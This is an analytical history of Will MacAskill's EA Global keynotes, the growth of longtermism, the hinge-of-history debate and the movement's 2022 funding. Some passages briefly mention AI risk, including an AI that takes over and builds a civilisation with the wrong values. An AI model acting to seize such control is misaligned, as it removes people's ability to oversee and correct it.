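# Will MacAskill's EA Global keynotes and the rise of longtermism

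## EA Global and MacAskill's talks from 2015 to 2018

EA Global is the main conference series of effective altruism (EA), a project and movement that uses evidence and reason to find out how to do the most good, and acts on the findings. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity with its roots in Oxford, has run the series since 2015. Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher who helped to start the movement, has often opened or closed the conference. According to his own biography, the organisations he co-founded include Giving What We Can (2009), whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities; 80,000 Hours (2011), which gives career advice; and CEA. He dates CEA to 2012, while CEA's *Our history* gives 2011.

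MacAskill's early talks don't fit neatly with the common view that his talks moved steadily from global poverty to the far future and established AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe) as a topic at the conference along the way.

In effective altruism, a cause area is a broad problem to which people can direct money or careers. *Definition of EA* (MacAskill, 2018) gives extreme poverty, farm animal welfare and risks of human extinction as examples. Extinction risks are the clearest example of existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently destroy its potential.

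In 2015 MacAskill's public case for effective altruism centred on poverty. His book *Doing Good Better*, published that July, set out five questions for judging a cause: how many people benefit and by how much, whether this is the most effective thing one can do, whether the area is neglected, what would have happened otherwise, and how likely success is and how good it would be. In an interview for the Center for Global Development's *Doing Good Is No Place for Emotion* (2015), he asked donors to look past the latest natural disaster to the "ongoing disasters" of poor countries, where easily preventable diseases killed seventy jumbo jets' worth of children a day. Most of the movement's charities also focused on poverty. *Effective altruism is a big tent* (2015), by Hutchinson and a colleague, listed Giving What We Can, GiveWell (which researches and recommends charities), The Life You Can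 Save and Charity Science as broadly focused on the developing world.

The interview took place at that year's main conference, which ran from 31 July to 2 August on Google's campus in Mountain View, according to NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The organisers filed the recordings under San Francisco. The recording of MacAskill's opening talk has no transcript, but according to its one-line description he introduced effective altruism, why it matters, and its virtues and history. *EA Global Videos* (2015), an index of the programme, lists him as giving the last talk too, after sessions on poverty, animals and AI risk. That talk, *State of the Effective Altruism Union*, also has no transcript, but going by its published summary, he closed on the movement's long-run prospects even in the year of *Doing Good Better*. The summary concerns obstacles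 to a future in which most world leaders devote their lives to maximising happiness and minimising suffering.

### The 2016 keynote

A year later MacAskill gave the opening keynote with Toby Ord, the philosopher with whom he had founded Giving What We Can. The schedule for EA Global (2016) put them in Zellerbach Hall on Saturday 6 August. The full transcript of their keynote begins with how they met. In the spring of 2009, when both were Oxford graduate students, they sat down in a college graveyard, planning to talk for an hour, and ended up talking for five. Ord told him about intestinal worms, the quality-adjusted life year (a unit for comparing the benefits of medical treatments), how much different meats harm animals, and his commitment to give away most of his future earnings. Ord also said that he worried about existential risk, and MacAskill told the audience that at the time he thought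 Ord was "literally insane".

According to the anecdote, existential risk already came up in the conversation that led to Giving What We Can, six months before the charity existed. MacAskill's opinion of the idea changed enough between 2009 and 2016 that he told the story at his own expense.

Ord used his half to give a history, comparing effective altruism's pursuit of the good to the scientific revolution's pursuit of truth. He traced how medicine and then foreign aid had come to test what works. For example, experts had long argued without testing over whether to charge a small sum for malaria nets, until somebody ran the test and found that giving them away was better. He then asked why, if these ideas are so good, nobody had acted on them before. Part of his answer was that the opportunities are new, and his examples already included extinction alongside poverty and animals. Aid as we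 know it dates from the 1950s and good evidence about it from the 1990s. Factory farming became widespread in the 1960s. Natural risks of extinction come to less than a tenth of a percent per century by Ord's estimate, and humanity acquired the power to destroy itself only with the thermonuclear stockpiles of the 1950s and 1960s.

MacAskill began his half with the past year's achievements, which were mostly about poverty. GiveWell had moved more than $100 million to its top charities, which paid for eight million bed nets, fifteen million deworming tablets and cash transfers that doubled the incomes of 50,000 households. He estimated that this had saved 10,000 lives or more, but warned against taking such estimates literally. Giving What We Can had launched with 23 members and now gained more than that every two weeks. It had almost 2,000 members and almost $800 million in pledges. Animal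 Charity Evaluators, a counterpart to GiveWell for animal charities, had moved a little over $800,000.

None of MacAskill's figures measured work on existential risk. This is weak evidence about his priorities, though, because averted catastrophes can't be counted the way bed nets can, so a talk that uses growth as evidence will focus more on poverty whatever the speaker believes. When he turned to the problems that a much larger movement could solve, he named global poverty, factory farming and global catastrophic risks as the three priority causes, but neither he nor Ord named AI.

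Between the figures and the list of causes he set a thought experiment. Suppose that the movement went on doubling every 18 months for ten years. Ten years hold 120 months, or about 6.7 doublings, and 2 to the power of 6.7 is a little over 100. Pledges of $800 million would become roughly $80 billion, which MacAskill rounded up to $100 billion. GiveWell and its offshoot, the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, would be moving more than $10 billion a year, and hundreds of thousands of people would count themselves effective altruists. The rate was not extravagant by the standards of the moment, since Ord had just put membership growth at about 90% a year, a doubling every 13 months. For twenty years out MacAskill dropped the sums and imagined a change in common sense, with presidents and prime ministers running on effective altruist ideas. (A second factor of 100 would have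 meant some $8 trillion in pledges.)

He called all this very unlikely but a real possibility, and his argument depends on both claims. Expected value is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. If even a small chance of changing how people everywhere think about helping others is worth an enormous amount, then a good part of the expected value of present work lies in what the movement might become decades later, as MacAskill concluded. This is a kind of long-run reasoning, applied to the future of a social movement rather than to the future of humanity, as in later talks.

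Ten years later, Giving What We Can reported 10,000 pledgers in *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026), five times as many as in 2016 but far short of a hundred times. Pledges had reached $2.5 billion by March 2022, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges* (2022), but doubling every 18 months would have taken them past $10 billion by then. The pledged money may not all be donated. In 2024, on its fifteenth birthday, Giving What We Can predicted that its members would donate over $1 billion over their lifetimes.

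The grantmakers did better. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* lists $427 million directed in the year to January 2026. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), announced that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. Together, without adjusting for money counted in both totals, that is about a seventh of the $10 billion. MacAskill had said that the trend would probably not hold, so these totals don't contradict him, but they do suggest that the chance he was weighing was small.

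### Cause X

MacAskill thought that the larger benefit of a movement that size might be moral progress rather than better use of money, and his argument for this has become the best-known part of the keynote. He argued that every past generation committed grave wrongs that seemed normal at the time, such as slavery, the subjugation of women and the persecution of people who were not heterosexual. Even Aristotle, who spent his life thinking about how to live ethically, did not realise that keeping slaves might be wrong. It is therefore very unlikely that the present generation has noticed all of its own wrongs. There are probably major moral problems today that we have not recognised or have set aside for bad reasons. MacAskill called such a problem Cause X and concluded that finding it is arguably one of the most important aims effective altruists could have.

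The long and consistent record of past wrongs is good inductive evidence that unrecognised ones exist today. The case for searching for them is shakier. Even if Cause X exists, looking for it could be a poor use of time if deliberate searching rarely finds such things or if work on known problems does more good per hour. The keynote contained evidence on both sides. Aristotle spent a lifetime thinking and still missed the obvious. But Ord, a little earlier, had praised Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who in 1780 was already arguing for equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery, the decriminalisation of homosexuality and concern for animals. Bentham reached these views by working out what a principle implied, which is roughly the method MacAskill was recommending.

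The argument gives no way to tell which cause to choose. MacAskill observed that people would have laughed at animal welfare or existential risk 200 years ago, but they would also have laughed at many ideas that were wrong, so ridicule tells us little about an idea's merit. His historical examples all involve groups that people left out of moral consideration. That pattern favours, if anything, looking for other overlooked victims, who could be insects as easily as people not yet born. Someone who already believed in an unusual cause could present it as Cause X, whether or not it was a good candidate.

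The passage was later published by itself as MacAskill's *Moral Progress and Cause X*, with a list of practical suggestions after the speech. The list suggests becoming a researcher, working at a think tank or funding research organisations. It names the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Foundational Research Institute. It also directs mathematically inclined readers to workshops connected with MIRI. Whoever compiled the list had a fairly definite idea of where Cause X might lie, but the suggestions are not in the keynote and do not follow from its argument.

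In the talk itself, however, MacAskill described effective altruism as a method, the pursuit of a question, rather than a fixed set of charities or problems. This fit the conference theme, effective altruism as an intellectual project. His examples of open questions were whether gene editing could end malaria, whether meat substitutes could end factory farming, and whether better forecasting could predict geopolitical events. He asked people to spend the weekend on the most important issue on which they might be badly wrong, and to applaud anyone who changed their mind. He also closed the conference with a summary and a call to action, according to EA Global's description of *Closing session (2016)*, a recording without a transcript. He continued to worry about unseen wrongs, and in January 2018 80,000 Hours titled an interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as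 moral monsters* (2018).

### Coordination and curiosity, 2017 and 2018

MacAskill's 2017 opening talks in Boston and San Francisco are also available only as recordings and one-sentence descriptions. In Boston, according to the published description, he celebrated the past year's successes, made recommendations for the movement and announced EA Grants, a funding scheme that CEA ran until 2020. In San Francisco he encouraged a shift from doing good as individuals to doing good as a coordinated community. He referred back to that talk in 2018, recalling how much the previous year's conference had emphasized shared aims and trust between people with different views.

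Slate Star Codex's *Fear And Loathing At Effective Altruism Global 2017* (2017) describes a conference where analysts who had moved hundreds of millions of dollars mixed with people working on wild animal suffering and, in one case, on whether fundamental particles can suffer. The blogger, who attended, had assumed that MacAskill only tolerated the stranger groups, but found him well informed about them and protective of them. In his closing speech, MacAskill urged the audience to "keep EA weird" and gave examples of bizarre-looking ideas that the mainstream had come to accept. His slide showed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI.

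In his opening talk in San Francisco in 2018, MacAskill discussed the difficulty of building a community that coordinates closely and also stays weird. He used Sparta to represent a community organised like an army, with one goal, uniform beliefs and a clear hierarchy. He contrasted it with Athens, which represented open argument, where anyone might accost anyone in the square and the better case was supposed to win.

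MacAskill expected his audience to prefer Athens, and he gave reasons for that preference. A Spartan movement may be aiming at the wrong thing, and its members can come to treat certain beliefs as signs of belonging, as he thought environmentalists had done with opposition to nuclear power. An Athenian movement appeals to more people and is less prone to infighting over small differences. But he also took the case for Sparta seriously. People who share beliefs and values can delegate to each other without checking up, and they get things done. He contrasted them with a group of philosophers he had recently tried to lead to a bar, who stopped outside because nobody thought to open the door.

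Some pressures also push any growing movement towards Sparta, whether or not its members want that. Organisations prefer to hire people who share their outlook, and they give more help to people who will act as they would. As the body of ideas grows, nobody can check everything, so members defer to a few trusted judges and much depends on those few being right.

MacAskill's answer was to build "an army of philosophers" who would agree on abstract principles but could disagree about causes. They would all aim to do the most good rather than just enough, form beliefs in a scientific and roughly Bayesian way (adjusting their confidence as evidence comes in), count everyone equally, and give wellbeing great weight. Strong norms of cooperation would create the trust that Sparta gets from uniformity, and a tolerant culture would make it safe to hold odd views.

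This may not be enough. A charity that works on one cause will still want staff who believe in that cause, and agreement about method does not change that incentive. MacAskill offered norms and culture as remedies, but proposed no change in how organisations hire or fund. He also did not mention that people are likely to defer to a conference keynote by the movement's best-known philosopher.

MacAskill proposed an experiment in which each person would spend part of the weekend trying to believe the opposite of something central to their view of the world. He likened this to simulated annealing, a search technique in which a computer sometimes takes a random step to avoid getting stuck on a solution that is merely better than its neighbours. The change had to be a real reversal, so somebody who expected advanced AI soon should not just imagine that it would come even sooner. MacAskill chose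 to reverse his own trust in simple, elegant moral theories over common-sense intuitions. He said that giving this up would mean believing that his whole career had been a waste of time.

MacAskill argued for the same attitude in his closing talk, *Why should effective altruists embrace uncertainty?* He began by pointing out how recent many basic ideas are. Probability theory is a few centuries old, and before it people could hardly have made sense of worrying about a small chance of extinction. Utilitarianism in its modern form dates from the 18th century. Doctors began to practise evidence-based medicine only in the late 1960s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new lives, took off with Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. He dated AI safety to the early 2000s. If people keep discovering ideas this important, there are presumably more to find.

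MacAskill used AI safety here as evidence that outlooks change. He did not argue that it deserved more money or attention than other causes. By the same reasoning, an idea that came to prominence within twenty years could also lose its place to a newer one.

His second argument drew on people in the movement who had changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had for years dismissed what MacAskill called the "loopy" ideas of effective altruism, but came to take the long-term future and the moral status of animals very seriously. MacAskill himself had trusted the scientific establishment to produce reliable answers until he found mistakes in the global health estimates he had relied on. His colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had once counted advanced nanotechnology among the existential risks, but now thought the case was much overblown. Eric Drexler, who had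 promoted the technology for decades as a route to radical abundance, was no longer sure whether it would be good or bad. Though MacAskill did not draw the comparison, nanotechnology is the most telling of these examples for thinking about AI, because it shows that researchers can stop considering a technology an existential risk.

There are also questions that nobody can yet answer. It usually seems right to multiply an outcome's value by its probability, but people become uneasy when the probability is tiny and the value is vast, and the calculation breaks down when values are infinite. MacAskill noted that this especially troubles "long-termists", who treat positively influencing the long-term future as a key moral priority. It is also unclear which beings matter morally, and whether insects are among them. Small changes alter who is ever born, and most of an action's effects lie in the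 very distant future, where we cannot predict them at all. MacAskill knew of almost no work that tried to model these effects.

MacAskill drew three pieces of advice from this. People should gather more information and continue doing research. They should keep their options open, since a path that looks unpromising now may look better later. And they should favour actions that seem good from many different worldviews. His example was reducing the chance of a war between great powers, which he expected to keep endorsing however much his other beliefs changed.

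## The case for longtermism and the hinge of history dispute

At EA Global London in 2019, MacAskill discussed the book he was writing about the long-term future. The short description of the recording also lists his successes and difficulties at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, how his views had changed over the past year, and ways to grow the movement. The following spring, the organisers cancelled the San Francisco meeting because of the coronavirus, and EA Global (2020) announced a virtual conference for 21 and 22 March instead. MacAskill gave closing remarks, but the description of that recording contains only his biography. Podchaser's *Fireside chat* (2022), a listing of his appearance at London 2021, gives only his biography and the title of his forthcoming book, *What We Owe the Future*.

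MacAskill held a question session at EAGxVirtual in 2020, one of the locally organised EAGx events outside the main EA Global series. In the session, which is fully transcribed as *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he described his plans for the book, took questions on climate change, careers and the movement's growth, and defended his doubts that the present is the most important time in history. As a preview of the book, he recommended a lecture he had given that year for the psychologist Steven Pinker's class at Harvard.

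### The case for longtermism

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the view that the value of our actions depends mainly on their effects on the very long-run future. MacAskill explained the difference in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (2020), a podcast by Wiblin and Harris. He compared plain longtermism to environmentalism, which involves particular concern for the environment but not necessarily the belief that it outweighs everything else.

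At Harvard, MacAskill called longtermism his biggest realisation in ten years of work on effective altruism. He defined it as the claim that, to do the most good, we should focus on the changes to society that most improve the very long-term future. This definition is closer to the strong version of longtermism. He based the claim on four premises.

He began with the premise that future people matter morally. Suppose you drop a glass bottle on a quiet hiking trail and leave the pieces. Somebody a hundred years in the future then video-calls you, says they have cut a hand on the glass, and asks you to tidy up. The call might surprise you, but you wouldn't think the date made the injury unimportant. MacAskill hoped his Harvard audience would find the premise relatively uncontroversial. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had collected feedback forms while touring with a talk on the book's main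 argument, and that the most common objection was that future people don't matter, or "why should I care?" Roughly half of the listeners who had known little about the ideas rated the talk six or seven out of seven for how convincing it was.

He then argued that there may be a vast number of future people. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old and a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years, which would leave us another 800,000. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. Even on the cautious estimate, future people would outnumber the living by thousands to one. The third premise was that society neglects them, since they can't vote, sue or bargain with us.

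MacAskill expected the most resistance to the last premise, that we can predictably affect how the very long run goes. He compared civilisation to a cruise liner sailing from London to New York, and people trying to improve it to a swimmer pushing on the hull. His friends calculated that about a day of pushing would bring the ship to Venezuela instead, if the captain didn't correct the course. He also gave three kinds of real examples. Seven per cent of the carbon dioxide we emit will still be in the atmosphere after 100,000 years. A war or an engineered pandemic could cause a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, though he thought this unlikely. Moral values also last, so societies that farmed with the plough, which rewards upper-body strength, still have fewer women in paid work and politics than societies that used the hoe.

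The evidence about values is striking but only partly supports the premise. It shows that old changes can have very long-lasting effects, but not that anyone at the time could have foreseen them. The adoption of the plough influenced modern labour markets, for example, but early farmers didn't intend this. A longtermist needs effects that are both lasting and predictable. MacAskill knew of this difficulty, since he had told EA Global in 2018 that nobody could predict most of an action's distant effects.

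At this stage, MacAskill was making the case for the far future largely without AI. He gave it a single paragraph near the end of the lecture, as one of four areas for a career. He said that AI deserved a lecture of its own, but he ranked movement-building above it. Wiblin and Harris's summary of his January 2020 interview lists, among its topics, why AI now stood out "a bit less" to him as a pivotal technology.

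### Giving now or giving later

Somebody can accept all four premises and still doubt that now is the time to act on them. If most value lies in the far future, the best time to influence it could be today or centuries from now. Many longtermists believed they were living at the decisive moment. MacAskill challenged this belief in a September 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, then rewrote his argument as a chapter for a volume in honour of Derek Parfit, who had written that "we live during the hinge of history".

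In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), MacAskill began with the case for patient philanthropy, which means investing resources now to do more good with them later. He counted recruiting more altruists as investment, as well as saving money. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 grows to about $17,000 in 200 years, as Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper notes. If returns are one percentage point higher than economic growth, the fund also becomes seven times larger as a share of the world economy. Someone who cares equally about people at all times loses very little by waiting 200 years out of a possible billion.

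The sum depends on somebody protecting the fund and its purpose for two centuries. If there were a 1% chance each year of losing it all, the fund would have about a 13% chance of lasting that long, and the expected value of the dollar would fall to about $2,300. That is still a large return, so the case for waiting still holds, but it is sensitive to small risks.

Unusually good opportunities today could outweigh the gain from waiting. MacAskill identified two views of history on which such opportunities exist. On the "Time of Perils" view, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, humanity is now powerful enough to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid doing so, and the danger will later pass. On the "Value Lock-In" view, some technology will soon let whoever controls it fix their values permanently. The best-known version comes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky,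 who expect AI more intelligent than humans to determine the whole future, according to its own goals or those of the people who control it.

### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill defined the influence of a time as the expected good one can do by directly spending a unit of resources then, rather than investing it. This depends partly on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of history, but had no way of finding this out, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. His version of the hinge of history claim is that, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, we are among the very most influential.

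He first argued that this claim has a tiny probability before you look at any evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should start by reasoning as if you were a random member of the population. For example, your initial chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, your initial chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion are still to come, it is one in a hundred million.

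MacAskill estimated that raising the claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence that favours it by a factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about three. The arguments for the two pictures of history are informal and concern events that haven't happened, so he saw no reason to give them millions of times the weight of a good trial.

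He also thought the claim "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack is equally improbable, but if the cards come out in perfect sequence, you suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if you conclude that you live at the most important moment ever, the more likely explanation is an error in your reasoning. People easily overrate their own times. More than two thousand years ago Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, urged his ruler to unify the world because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

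A separate argument draws on the past. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, didn't know of most threats to humanity's survival, and thought slavery and torture were proper. We would rather this person had left their money to us than spent it trying to improve the long-run future. MacAskill thought the same was true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970. Our ability to do good has grown mainly because our scientific and moral knowledge has grown. That growth should continue, so people in the future will probably use our money better than we can.

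He granted that living on a single planet should make us think the hinge claim is much more likely. One disaster could end everything, and any one person controls a larger share of civilisation's resources than they would if it were spread across the stars. But we may stay on Earth for thousands of years yet, and a second planet would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence.

The other consideration, which he thought the strongest, is the speed of economic and technological change. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. If it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, output per atom in the galaxy would be ten million trillion times today's total world output, so growth must slow. If the critical inventions tend to arrive in periods of fast growth, ours is a likely period for them.

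These concessions weaken the argument from low odds more than MacAskill's comparison with a medical trial suggests. He allowed that anyone who sees a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that it falls within our 10,000 years. That replaces odds of one in many millions with one in ten. Spreading the 10% evenly over about a hundred centuries gives this century 0.1%, the bottom of the 0.1% to 1% range that he had offered in 2019 while calling the figures made-up and unstable. The astronomical numbers matter little to a donor choosing between this century and the next few.

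### Ord and Mogensen's replies

Toby Ord spoke at the same London conference in 2019 and described the present very differently. He asked whether we could be living at one of the most influential times that will ever be, and his answer was close to the Time of Perils view. He called our period "the precipice" and dated it from the first atomic bomb. He used the fossil record to estimate that natural extinction risk is no more than about one in 10,000 per century. He judged existing man-made risks to be about 30 times larger than natural ones. He put emerging risks, chiefly engineered pandemics and AI, at about 50 times the existing man-made risks, or roughly one in six over the coming century.

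A risk of one in six per century can't last, because humanity would have only about a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries of it. Either we reduce the risk or it ends us. This gives Ord a reason to think the dangerous period is short, which MacAskill's argument from growth can't provide for any particular century. But Ord's reasoning depends on the one-in-six estimate, which he said largely reflected his own beliefs about pandemics, AI and unknown dangers, and which he didn't expect every reader to share. MacAskill thought this kind of informal judgement was too weak to overcome the odds.

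Ord also disputed the odds in the discussion under MacAskill's post. He argued that early people should start with a higher chance of being influential than later ones, because some events can happen only once. If humanity goes extinct or its values become permanently fixed, nobody afterwards can have much influence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of an event that hasn't yet occurred, gives 1/(n + 2) for the next period after n periods without the event. After some 2,000 centuries of *Homo sapiens*, that comes to about one in 2,000 for the next century. Ord favoured a similar method, the Jeffreys prior, and thought that MacAskill's method ruled out extinction this century almost by assumption.

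In his paper MacAskill called the proposal a red herring, because its results change with the choice of starting point and it would have predicted that the most influential people lived long ago. He had also objected in the discussion that the chances given by Laplace's rule needn't add up to one. If there will only ever be three people, the rule gives them a combined chance of three quarters of being the most influential, although one of them must be. Ord answered that he wouldn't apply the rule where the total population is known. He was estimating when a decisive event will come, while MacAskill was estimating who will rank highest. The timing of the event seems the more natural place to start for someone deciding whether to act now, though influence also depends on whether anyone can affect the event.

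Andreas Mogensen, a colleague at the Global Priorities Institute, criticized this definition in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022). Mogensen argued that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, so if we knew the claim was true, preventing extinction would not be urgent. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, a time when our survival is in doubt.

MacAskill's odds no longer follow if the argument is repaired in the obvious way, by saying that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. Let N be the number of future people in millions. The chance of being in the top million is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, which is very different from one divided by the average of N. Short futures contribute most to that average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone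 contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. Mogensen noted that this is some thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

The correction is right, but part of MacAskill's argument still stands. Almost all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity dies out soon. If we survive and spread to the stars, the initial chance that we are the most influential people ever is as small as before, and MacAskill took Parfit to hold that we would be the most influential in that case.

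Mogensen's criticism of the argument from growing knowledge is more damaging. He pointed out that the argument implies we are the most influential people so far, which is improbable by MacAskill's own rule. He also found the line between spending and investing unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, yet changing a society's values apparently counts as spending. A longtermist who spends money to improve the far future is also already investing in the ordinary sense.

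Even a clear trend may not favour waiting. If the good people could do by spending and the good they could do by investing had risen equally since 1600, the history would give no reason to prefer either today. MacAskill needed to compare the two at each date, but he traced only the value of spending. His example of 1600 suggests that investing was better then, but it can't establish that it still is.

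### How MacAskill's view changed

In the 2020 *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he said that his position hadn't changed very much, and regretted that the debate had focused on initial odds. He now gave more weight to what is distinctive about the present, above all the growth rate. He had become somewhat more sympathetic to the idea that growth could rise from 3% to 5%, 10% or more this century, which had moved him a little towards the hinge view. But he said the useful question for a donor is how influential this particular year is, since a donor waits most of the time and then "pounce[s]".

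He took the same attitude to the movement, advising it to "stay small and get better". Its ideas might last for centuries, so he thought getting them right in the coming years mattered more than spreading them fast. He had also become more interested in improving humanity's future than in preventing extinction, because the more he studied extinction, the harder it seemed to kill everybody. He counted work on AI as improving the future, since an AI that took over might still build an enormous civilisation, but with the wrong values.

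Two years later he remained sympathetic to patience. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), MacAskill wrote that he didn't think a hinge moment was dramatically more likely in the next decade than between 2072 and 2082, and that our understanding of how to do good improves every year. But he wanted the movement to give far more right away. He argued that each extra dollar spent at any one time does less good, so even a patient donor should spread out their spending, giving perhaps a few per cent a year. He saw recruiting supporters as an investment, and estimated that it had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million. Much of the $30 billion was the paper fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. MacAskill also wrote that it seemed wrong to hold such wealth while people suffered, though he described this as a feeling, not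 an argument from impact.

By 2025 he had moved much further. When 80,000 Hours asked about his old scepticism, he said he had "really changed" his view on AI timelines. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years, followed by a very rapid rise in capabilities. He contrasted the "outside view", which treats the present as one time among many and expects broad trends to continue, with the "inside view", which works from the mechanisms that drive change. He had been informally comparing their predictions since writing the argument, which he recalled doing in 2017 (the post dates from 2019). He thought certain people in his community who took the inside view had consistently been right about the spread of the coronavirus, the date of a vaccine, solar power and progress in AI.

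This is a weak test. MacAskill said he wished he had done it more formally, and a list of successes compiled afterwards tends to leave out the failures. One such failure was his colleagues' old fears about nanotechnology, which he had recalled in 2018.

As further reasons, he told 80,000 Hours that AI models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, so AI might soon automate its own development, and that the growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency was now well documented. Investment in AI was also rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For that reason he expected unusually fast progress over the next five to ten years, which he called "a special time". In the paper he had objected that fast growth couldn't distinguish our century from the next few, but a one-off surge of investment does pick out a particular decade.

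He changed his view only partly. He told 80,000 Hours that the next decade is special, but he didn't say that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He didn't withdraw his argument about initial odds or say that donors should stop investing, and he volunteered that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, didn't share many of his new views. He also kept part of the earlier case for patience, which advised leaving problems to wiser successors, though these successors might now arrive within a few years. He agreed that we could leave many of the challenges that advanced AI would bring, though not all, to a future superintelligence that shares our aims.

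## The 2022 talks and What We Owe the Future

MacAskill published his book on longtermism in August 2022, but the EA Global talk of his with the fullest surviving description from that year was about the movement's new money. He gave it in London in the spring, opening the conference with Amy Labenz, who ran CEA's events. The recording has no transcript. According to the description in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast EA Talks*, he reminisced briefly, advised people on how to use the conference, and encouraged them to be ambitious. He also asked them to think of the opportunity to do good as an enormous responsibility, discussed some risks to the movement's culture, and gave examples of its most successful projects. The description mentions neither the far future nor AI.

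Later that year, he opened the San Francisco conference in a conversation with Toby Ord, hosted by Simran Dhaliwal. The recording also has no transcript, and its description doesn't give the topics. It is unclear whether he spoke at the Washington conference in September. My Podcast Data lists no session from that conference, but it covers only 50 of the podcast's 602 episodes.

### Ambition and its risks

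MacAskill explained his thinking about money at length in *EA and the current funding situation*, which he posted on 10 May. He said the talk had a related theme but different emphases, so the figures and arguments below come from the post, and he may not have used them in the talk.

He began with CEA's first office, which it rented in 2013 in the badly lit basement of an estate agent's. About a dozen people worked there and ate baguettes and hummus for lunch every day. Salaries started at £15,000, and at first CEA could pay them only because MacAskill had lent it £7,000, his entire savings. By 2022 Open Philanthropy could draw on about $14 billion from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried had an estimated $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it.

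Spending such sums well would be hard. MacAskill estimated that at a real return of 5%, the movement's assets would earn about $2 billion a year. Bankman-Fried's new foundation, the FTX Future Fund, aimed to give between $100 million and $1 billion in 2022. Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang together had about $30 billion, which would earn $1.5 billion a year at that rate. If the fund gave $300 million, it would fall $1.2 billion short of spending even those returns.

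MacAskill thought the movement could fail by commission, doing harm with its money. Lavish spending would put off morally serious people, and researchers might come to believe whatever got them grants. Weak projects could continue when they should close, and some projects could do more harm than good. The movement could also fail by omission, by being too timid to turn the money into results. He thought this was more likely, partly because critics attack organisations for their mistakes but hardly ever attack anyone for not founding one. Even the Gates Foundation, which gave away about $6 billion a year, was distributing less than half the return on its founders' and Warren Buffett's wealth.

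MacAskill called the right attitude "judicious ambition". Being judicious meant avoiding extravagance, keeping a high bar for grants, closing weaker projects and consulting others about possible harms. Being ambitious meant building projects that could absorb far more money, and trying things out rather than studying them at length. In his example, a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000, and 99 achieve nothing, but the last reveals a way to spend $100 million that is 20% better than the alternative. The funder has spent $10 million to gain the equivalent of $20 million.

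He applied similar arithmetic to recruitment. If a $200 place on an introductory retreat has more than a one in 500,000 chance of producing a donor who gives $100 million, the expected donations exceed the cost. Judging by the movement's record, the chance seemed far higher. He credited outreach with raising more than $30 billion, 150 times its cost.

Nearly all of that $30 billion matches the wealth of two men at one company. MacAskill acknowledged this weakness, writing that funding could fall a lot "especially if FTX crashes". He added that even somebody who doubted the movement could repeat such a success should expect much better than 10 to 1. But he also used the fortune to argue that earlier caution had been a mistake. Ord had once valued a Giving What We Can pledge at $70,000, which some people had called too optimistic. MacAskill replied that if Bankman-Fried gave away his wealth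 and the other 7,000 members gave nothing, each pledge would still have been worth $2 million. That average depends entirely on Bankman-Fried's wealth, so it is only as reliable as the estimate of his wealth.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote the first reply to the post and raised a risk he thought MacAskill had mostly missed. He argued that having so much money available would reward deception and attract people willing to deceive. Organisers, he wrote, could no longer be confident that newcomers to EA Global shared their aims and weren't just there for the funding. Habryka was right to worry about deception, but most of his examples concerned people seeking grants, and the person whose deception did the most damage was a donor.

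The post shows that the far future had done little to displace poverty in MacAskill's public case for the movement. To make readers proud of effective altruism's record, he cited the Against Malaria Foundation, which had raised $460 million, protected 400 million people for two years each, and saved about 100,000 lives. He had used bed nets the same way in his 2016 keynote.

### What We Owe the Future

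The book's core argument restates most of the case MacAskill had made at Harvard. It has four steps: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, we can affect their lives, and so helping them is a key priority of our time. The third step had been the weak point at Harvard, because people can rarely foresee lasting effects, such as those of the plough.

MacAskill gives a better answer in the book. He judges a change by its significance (how much better or worse it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). If a campaign brings about a reform fifty years early, it deserves credit for only those fifty years of benefit. Over a million years, most changes score badly on persistence or contingency. The exceptions are events that can't be undone, such as extinction, and someone trying to prevent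 one doesn't need to predict the following centuries in detail.

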